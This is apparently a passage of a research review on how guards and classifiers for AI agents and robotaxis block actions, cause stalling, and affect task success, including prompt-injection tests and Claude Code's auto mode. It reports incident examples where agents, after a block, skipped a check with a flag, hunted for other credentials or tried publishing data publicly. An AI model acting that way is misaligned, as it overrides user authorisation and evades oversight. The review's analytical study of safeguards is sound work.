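A guard that only blocks would have stopped the agent at the same points, but after step 4 the agent wouldn't have known that the cabin class was the problem. In a similar test task, a guard called AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative. In 5 runs, the agent never booked a flight.

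MENTOR finds the next call using a formal version of the manual, which a language model writes once for each set of rules. A program then treats the task as a game between the agent and an environment whose replies the agent can't control. It marks a call as unsafe if the call breaks a rule or makes a later breach unavoidable, much as the delivery drone's shield marked cells from which the wind could force a crash. It also marks calls that bring an unfinished duty closer to completion, and MENTOR gives these to the agent as advice. A solver checks arguments such as the cabin class and looks for permitted values. The formal rules may still misstate the manual, and agents complied less often when weaker models wrote the rules.

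### Scores with and without guidance

Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR mainly on two benchmarks, MANTRA and AgentOrca, which gave them six sets of tasks with written procedures. The agents were four open models with up to 27 billion parameters and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each agent attempted each task five times, and the main score is the share of tasks in which all five runs succeeded. This measure is strict, because an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, independently on each run, will succeed five times in a row only 59 per cent of the time.

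One set, Operations, has 47 tasks such as installing software. The agent must check the software's security tier and scan it for vulnerabilities before installing it, then archive the scan report. These are the results for Gemma 4, a small open model from Google:

| Guard | All five runs succeed (%) | Average success per run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 63 |
| DynaGuard | 28 | 39 |
| Progent | 47 | 65 |
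| AgentSpec | 62 | 69 |
| MENTOR | 72 | 84 |

DynaGuard uses a language model to judge each call and explain its verdict. Progent uses a model to write rules and revise them during the task, while AgentSpec's rules are fixed. None of the three specifies which call the agent should make next. Progent made no clear difference, given standard errors of about 7 percentage points.

The fall from 51 to 28 per cent is harder to attribute to chance, and DynaGuard also lowered Gemma 4's average success per run on the other three MANTRA sets. A run succeeds only if it follows the manual, so a guard that enforced the manual correctly would block almost nothing in the runs that succeed without it and could hardly lower the score. DynaGuard must therefore have blocked many correct calls. In one Operations run, it wrongly flagged the scan report as unarchived and kept the agent from finishing.

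The most common failure Anand and colleagues observed with the other guards was stalling, in which the agent repeats a blocked call, or tries other blocked calls, until its budget runs out. In one airline task, Gemma 4 had to look up an old reservation and book a new flight. DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including simple searches, on the grounds that the user had to confirm every action, although the manual requires confirmation only for certain tasks. The agent cycled through the same three calls until it reached the limit. DynaGuard's judge receives only the calls that the tools carried out, so the earlier blocked calls were missing from its input and it gave the same explanation each time.

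If stalling explains a model's lower score, its number of calls should rise. On Operations, DynaGuard raised the average number of calls per task from 4.8 to 18.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 4.3 to 13.3 for Qwen3 8B. Gemma 4's average barely changed, from 5.2 to 5.3, so repeated calls can't account for its lower score. On the airline tasks, Gemma 4's average fell from 1.8 to 1.1, so the run with 50 blocked calls was unusual, and the model probably stopped too early more often than it stalled.

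AgentSpec offers a better test of guidance, because Anand and colleagues wrote its rules with the same procedure as MENTOR's. On 43 of the Operations tasks, the shares in which all five runs succeeded were as follows:

| Agent | No guard (%) | AgentSpec (%) | MENTOR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| Qwen3 8B | 28 | 19 | 58 |
| Gemma 4 | 56 | 56 | 70 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 60 | 77 | 70 |

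The three smaller agents did much better with MENTOR, while the largest did slightly better with AgentSpec. A capable agent may be able to work out the next step from the refusal alone. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of MENTOR's advice, because the two guards also use different rule languages and interpret the tools' text output differently. Running MENTOR with and without its advice would isolate that effect.

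Faults in a benchmark can also make a guard look worse than it is. The scorer for a third benchmark, SOP-Bench, ignored the arguments of tool calls. In its patient-intake tasks, 68 per cent of the Qwen3 8B runs scored as successful without a guard had registered a patient with details that contradicted what the agent had looked up. A guard that correctly blocked those registrations would have appeared to prevent success, so Anand and colleagues left SOP-Bench out of their main results.

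### Giving a reason for the refusal

*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals with and without a reason under the same rules. Its guard checks each tool call against a policy written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Five Qwen models, ranging from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms. A bare refusal stated only that the call had not run, while a refusal with feedback also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange.

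| | Task success (%) | Blocked calls | Distinct blocked actions | Actions recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 72.7 | – | – | – |
| Bare refusal | 68.9 | 983 | 620 | 34 |
| Refusal with feedback | 70.9 | 719 | 526 | 48 |

A blocked action counts as recovered if the agent met the missing requirement and then carried out the action. Feedback raised the share of recovered actions from 5.5 to 9.1 per cent and reduced repetition. The 2B model's attempts per blocked action, for example, fell from 1.9 to 1.4. The agents should never have carried out many of the blocked actions, so failing to recover an action was not always a failure.

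The bare refusal lowered task success by more than chance would explain. With feedback, success was 2.0 points higher than with the bare refusal, leaving a drop of 1.8 points, but neither difference was statistically significant. Each agent attempted each task only once per condition, so luck had a large influence. For the 27B model, success was 4.7 points lower with feedback than with the bare refusal. But in 35 of the 43 tasks that it solved only with the bare refusal, the guard never blocked anything in the feedback run, so the feedback can't have caused those failures.

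Without a guard, at least 33 calls that broke the policy took effect. With the guard, none did, which follows from its design. A language model also reviewed the conversations for breaches of the wider written policy. It flagged 9.7 per cent of conversations without a guard, 5.6 per cent when the guard gave bare refusals and 6.5 per cent when it gave feedback.

The bare refusal lowered task success by 8.6 points in retail and by less than 1 point in the other two domains. One retail rule allowed the agent to modify each order only once, which is stricter than the benchmark's own policy, and 158 of the blocked calls broke this rule. Some of the loss may therefore come from an overly strict guard rather than from how the agents handled refusals.

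The constraint itself reduced task performance more in a test against prompt injection, an attack that places instructions to the agent in the user's request or in text that a tool returns. Sankar and colleagues let the agents read records but not change them. The success rate of attacks in the request fell from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. Most of the tasks that the agents could no longer complete required a change to a record, such as a booking or a trade, or depended on registering a patient, which the guard blocked. In telecoms, where harmless tasks rarely needed such changes, success on them stayed at about 75 per cent.

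### Proposing a different action

LeanGuard can also search for a small change to a blocked call that keeps the user's intention and satisfies the policy, together with a proof that it does. Sankar and colleagues ran this search on recorded refusals after the tasks had ended. Of the 1,613 refusals under the policy, 252 were due to argument values, and the search repaired 88 of these, typically in about 2 milliseconds. Most of the repairs sent a refund to the original payment method.

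The effect of the repairs on task success is unknown because the agents never saw them. In 22 cases, the agent later made the repaired call on its own, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. The repairs therefore look useful, but an agent that finds the right correction may also be better at the rest of the task.

When a task is under attack, a guard may have to separate the user's request from the attacker's. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a guard, Tri-Guard, to choose among three responses. "Proceed" lets the action run, "refuse" ends the task, and "update" gives the agent a written analysis to use in revising its plan. The guard checks the revised plan, and the agent may revise it up to three times.

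The tests paired 51 ordinary tasks with 40 attacker instructions. The table gives results for Qwen3-32B when the attacker's instruction was in a tool's output. All three guards ran in the same feedback loop.

| Guard | Attack succeeded (%) | User's task completed (%) | Agent refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| TS-Guard, built to allow or block | 4.2 | 0.6 | 94.6 |
| Tri-Guard's base model, before training | 4.8 | 4.8 | 88.7 |
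| Tri-Guard | 6.1 | 61.6 | 13.9 |

All three guards stopped nearly all the attacks, but only Tri-Guard let the agent complete most of the users' tasks. With the other two guards, most runs ended in a refusal, so the agent could not recover. The agent's weights were the same in every row, so the improvement came from the guard's training. Averaged over four agents and two attack positions, Tri-Guard lowered attack success from 74.45 to 10.42 per cent and raised task completion from 28.45 to 68.60 per cent.

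The revisions rarely turned into loops. After an "update", 93.4 per cent of cases reached "proceed" or "refuse" at the next check, and 2.5 per cent used up all the attempts. This may be partly because the agent was instructed to follow the guard's guidance and not to treat a blocked action as the end of the task. On a separate benchmark, Tri-Guard raised Qwen3-32B's refusal rate on harmless tasks from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent.

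### Limited retries

A limit on retries stops an agent from repeating blocked calls indefinitely, but it can end a task that the agent might have completed. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested such a limit on 45 desktop tasks, each with an ordinary instruction and a hidden hazard. In one, the agent had to delete the YouTube entries from a browser's history and leave the rest. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the guard checking its actions was Gemini 3 Pro Preview. After a block, the agent received a reason and could try twice more before the run ended.

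The agent completed 62.2 per cent of tasks safely both with and without the guard. With the guard, unsafe completions fell from 17 runs (37.8 per cent) to 15 (33.3 per cent), and two runs ended after the agent had used up its retries. The safe completion rate stayed the same because the guard turned one unsafe run into a safe success but halted another run that had previously succeeded. Since 15 unsafe runs were still completed, the main problem was that the guard missed hazards. It classified 79.9 per cent of actions correctly in a separate test, but did much worse on actions taken from tasks like these.

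In *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the guard also allowed two retries, then permanently blocked the call and alerted a person. The benchmark's 580 scenarios cover everyday office and customer-service work, and about a third include a fault or an attack in a tool's response. The guard checked for wrong arguments, skipped tools and unnecessary calls. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, it turned 30 of 151 failed runs into successes and 2 of 429 successful runs into failures. Across six agents, overall scores rose by 2.8 to 7.7 points.

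This guard mainly corrected ordinary mistakes, so the study provides less evidence about refusals on safety grounds. The gains may also be too high, because the study used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to write the scenarios, run the guard and judge the results. The guard may have steered agents towards whatever that model rates as correct. However, the judge's verdicts matched those of human reviewers in 56 of 60 sampled cases.

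### Why agents stall

Blocked agents stall partly because they lack information. In LeanGuard, adding a reason to the refusal cut blocked calls by 27 per cent under identical rules. False information can also stall an agent, as when DynaGuard required a confirmation that the task didn't need. In such cases the agent may have no permitted way forward, and better training might not help.

Weak instruction-following explains other cases. Anand and colleagues describe a task in which Llama 3.1 8B had to treat a patient with low magnesium. It tried to give the patient milk before checking which foods were in stock. MENTOR blocked the call and supplied the exact call that would check the stock. The agent made other calls, tried the milk again, and ended the run with the patient untreated. The agent succeeded with another version of MENTOR, which masks the tokens of unsafe calls and makes those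 of useful calls more likely. That version raised Llama 3.1's scores on MANTRA from roughly 5–20 per cent to 30–60 per cent. Gemma 4 scored only 57 per cent with it on Operations, compared with 72 per cent with written advice, so written advice seems to suit agents that can act on it.

Model size alone doesn't predict whether feedback helps. In LeanGuard, feedback left the number of recovered actions at 5 for the smallest model, raised it from 3 to 10 for the largest, and lowered it from 9 to 8 for the 9B model.

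The evidence for distribution shift is weaker. Agents also repeat themselves without a guard. Naik and colleagues found that repeated calls to an unsuitable tool made up 20 to 32 per cent of failures in unguarded runs, so refusals can't be the only cause. But an agent may fail to follow refusals because its training contained few of them, in which case weak instruction-following and distribution shift are the same problem. A long run of identical refusals might also make repetition more likely, since language models tend to continue patterns in their context. Researchers could test this by replacing the run with a single sentence that gives the same information. If the agent then stopped repeating itself, the repeated text would be the cause.

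None of the five studies tested directly for distribution shift by comparing agents trained with and without the guard, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did with the drone. All five left the agents' weights unchanged, and Sun and colleagues trained the guard instead. Sankar and colleagues cite work that trains agents to act safely through reinforcement learning or artificial examples of risk, and work that trains theorem-proving models on feedback from Lean. The theorem-proving work is closer to training an agent with a guard, because Lean accepts or rejects what the model proposes and the model learns from the result. An agent trained this way on a guard's refusals could learn to meet a requirement before making a call, and could also learn what to do after a block. It would also learn the guard's mistakes, so a guard that wrongly required confirmation for every search could produce an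 agent that asks for it every time.

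## Records from deployed systems

Companies that run filtered systems record what those systems do and sometimes publish parts of the records. These records can show that a pattern occurs outside the laboratory and how often a filter acts. They rarely show what would have happened without the filter, because nobody repeats the same coding session or car journey with the filter off. Much of the published material comes from the operators or from investigators they hired.

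### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code originally asked the user for approval before it ran most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes a mode in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Claude Code can read files, and edit those inside the project, without a check. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier. It first runs a fast check that gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking. If that check flags an action, a slower one reasons about the action before deciding.

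When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the denial as the tool's result, with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer path and not work around the block, and the session continues. After 3 denials in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code stops the model and asks the user what to do, or ends the process if there is no user to ask. These limits cap the kind of stalling that Anand and colleagues observed in experiments, but they can also end tasks that the agent might have finished.

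Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The fast check alone blocked 8.5 per cent of benign actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4 per cent. The full classifier missed about nine (17 per cent) of 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistaken something in the conversation for the user's consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

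A rate of 0.4 per cent adds up over a long session. If the classifier checks 200 benign calls and errs independently on each, the chance of at least one wrong block is

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55.

More than half of such sessions would therefore include a mistaken refusal, so an agent that works for hours must be able to recover from one.

Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, however. If they were, the chance that the classifier would wrongly block three particular calls in a row would be about 1 in 16 million, and a harmless session would almost never reach the first limit. A harmless session that does reach it probably contains linked errors. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes one source of linked errors. By default, the classifier trusts only the working directory and the project's own online repositories, so it blocks routine work elsewhere, such as writing to a team's cloud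 storage, until someone adds that location to the settings. An agent whose task depends on that storage could be blocked at every attempt. After several blocks, Claude Code offers to draft the missing settings, which corrects the filter without changing the agent.

The most useful number for judging how blocks affect the agent would be the share from which it recovers. Anthropic says that a wrong block leads to one retry and that the agent "usually finds an alternative path", but gives no recovery rate. It also doesn't say whether Claude encountered such denials in training, so for some models, auto mode may not be a filter added only at deployment.

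When an agent's action fails or is blocked, the alternative it tries can be worse. In one of Anthropic's examples of what auto mode should block, adapted from its incident log, an agent's deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with a flag that skipped the check. In another, an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user how to proceed. The auto mode classifier did not cause the initial setback in any of these cases, but each contains the first half of the loop, in which something stops an action and the agent proposes a riskier one. Anthropic chose the cases as illustrations,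 so they do not show how common the pattern is.

### Auto mode since August 2026

On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps on those plans. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Enterprise accounts and non-interactive runs start with manual approval unless someone changes the setting. The limits of 3 and 20 denials have not changed.

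Anthropic also strengthened the classifier after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with artificial examples. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. These rates aren't comparable with the earlier 17 per cent, which came from an agent overstepping in ordinary work.

In a controlled study comparing the classifier with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding task and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6 per cent of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. This is good evidence that the classifier catches more dangerous commands than people clicking through prompts do. The study didn't measure what an agent does after a block.

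Records from actual use support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and they may have chosen it according to risk. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a customer story on Anthropic's website, quotes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode when working on production infrastructure. If others do the same, the manual sessions contain riskier work, and some of the difference is not due to the classifier.

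Gusto also found at least one denial in roughly 10 per cent of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. It may be, but at an error rate of 0.4 per cent, a session with 26 checked calls, all benign, has a 10 per cent chance of at least one mistaken denial. The figure also counts sessions rather than individual denials, so it can't show whether one denial tended to lead to another.

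### Waymo cars in a power cut

The two robotaxi cases below are a partial analogy. In each, a safety rule changed what the car did, but neither operator describes a separate filter that checked every action of a learned policy.

On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo (2026) explains in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that the car then waits for an answer, which usually comes quickly.

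The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, replies slowed, and some cars stood still at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company acknowledged that the backlog had added to congestion and said it was adapting the confirmation rule, which it had adopted early in its deployment, to its current scale.

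The rule worked for scattered requests but not for hundreds of cars facing the same problem at once. Suppose remote staff can answer 100 requests an hour and 150 arrive. After an hour, 50 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait half an hour, although each answer takes no longer than before. The waiting cars then slow the traffic around them. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. This kind of compounding happens across a fleet, because one car's caution makes the next car's surroundings harder to handle.

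According to the documents, the rule and the human support behind it were mostly to blame. By Waymo's count, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the driving system could usually handle them. But the system also had faults. It requested help at the kind of junction it could often handle alone, and Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections.

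How much harm the rule caused is less certain. Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more among the 829 cars operating in the affected area. In more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car later drove on by itself. The total includes stops caused by congestion, other drivers and routine traffic, so it isn't a count of confirmation delays. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo's figure counts stops, not cars. SFCTA says people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

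*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving self-driving cars that afternoon and evening, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The agency cautions that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut, and that busy staff probably left many incidents unrecorded.

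Some of the confirmations may have prevented collisions, and Waymo has published no comparison that would show how many, so this evidence does not establish that the cars should have crossed without asking. Waymo responded by giving the cars more information. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which reduces the number of requests, and a sudden rise in requests triggers an internal alert. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a Waymo director also said at a city hearing in March 2026 that the company could increase the supply of remote assistance to meet demand.

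### A Cruise car after a collision

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, struck her and stopped with her underneath. It should have waited there, but it pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

The movement was a safety measure. Cruise's cars responded to a collision by seeking what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of another crash. The response depended on the type of impact. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, reconstructed the sequence in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the same California commission:

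1. The pedestrian was so low and close to the car that its laser sensors could detect little more than a raised leg.
2. The collision system therefore misjudged her position and classified a frontal impact as a side impact.
3. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. A side impact triggered a move to the outermost lane.
4. The car was already in that lane, but an error in its map marked the lane's edge wrongly, so the car set off to find another place to stop.
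5. Her body resisted the movement and made a wheel slip. The car's fault monitor detected the mismatch in wheel speeds and brought the car to a halt.

The rule was unsuited to a person trapped under the car, when any movement is dangerous. Both the sensing and the rule failed, because the rule let the car move on an uncertain estimate of where the woman was. Koopman (2024) calculates in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car moved again about a twentieth of a second after stopping. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, too late to help because the car was already pulling over. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles, and NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, quotes the company's explanation that the collision system could make a car pull over when it should stay put.

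The learned part of the system is more relevant to the first impact than to the dragging. Cruise's cars used a learned model to predict how people and vehicles would move, and the car did not account for a possible collision between the other vehicle and the pedestrian. Exponent calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided hitting her, but the car sent its first braking command only 0.25 seconds before. Exponent still doubts that a human driver could have stopped in time.

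This case is therefore evidence of a faulty safety rule, not of a policy failing because it was trained without its filter. It resembles the experiments in one respect, since a safety response designed for ordinary collisions acted in a situation it was not designed for and made the outcome worse. A different safeguard, the fault monitor, limited the damage, and Koopman notes that without it the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

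Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote help after any collision, and suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have pushed Cruise towards moving its cars soon after a collision. The power cut that affected Waymo's cars illustrates the opposite risk, of waiting with no limit. The published version of Exponent's report leaves out much of the logic for choosing a stopping manoeuvre, so some details of Cruise's choice are not public. Koopman advises readers to assume that Cruise's reports present the company as favourably as possible.

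### What operators would need to log

Counts of denials or stops are not enough to tell whether a filter compounds errors. An operator would need four records for each intervention:

| Record | Coding agent | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| State before the intervention | Full context and the proposed call | Sensor data, tracked objects, map position and length of the help queue |
| Correction | Verdict, reason and the message the agent received | Planned movement, substituted movement and the rule that applied |
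| Time to recovery | Calls until the agent makes useful progress again or gives up | Seconds until the car resumes normal driving or someone retrieves it |
| Repeat interventions | Later denials, and whether they concern the same action | Later stops by the same car and by cars near it |

The cause of a stop has to be logged when the stop happens. Waymo points out that, without an expert review of each stop, people can't always tell from its stoppage data whether a car needed the remote help it received. Outsiders such as SFMTA have even less information, because Waymo treats the duration and location of the stops as confidential. SFMTA argues that the city needs this information to plan for emergencies.

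An operator could use such logs to test whether interventions cluster. If auto mode's wrong blocks were independent, about 4 per cent of them would be followed by another within the next ten benign checked calls. A much higher figure would suggest a loop, but it could also mean that some tasks contain many actions that look suspicious.

Auto mode's two stages offer a way to separate these explanations. For every benign call that the classifier wrongly blocks, the fast check flags about 20 others that the slower check then allows to run. If agents make more unsafe proposals and finish fewer tasks after a wrong block than after a flag that the slower check cleared, the block is a likely cause. The two groups will still differ in whatever led the slower check to block one and allow the other, so the comparison should also match sessions by task and earlier denials. People would also have to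 review a sample of the blocks, because the classifier's verdicts don't show which blocks were wrong.
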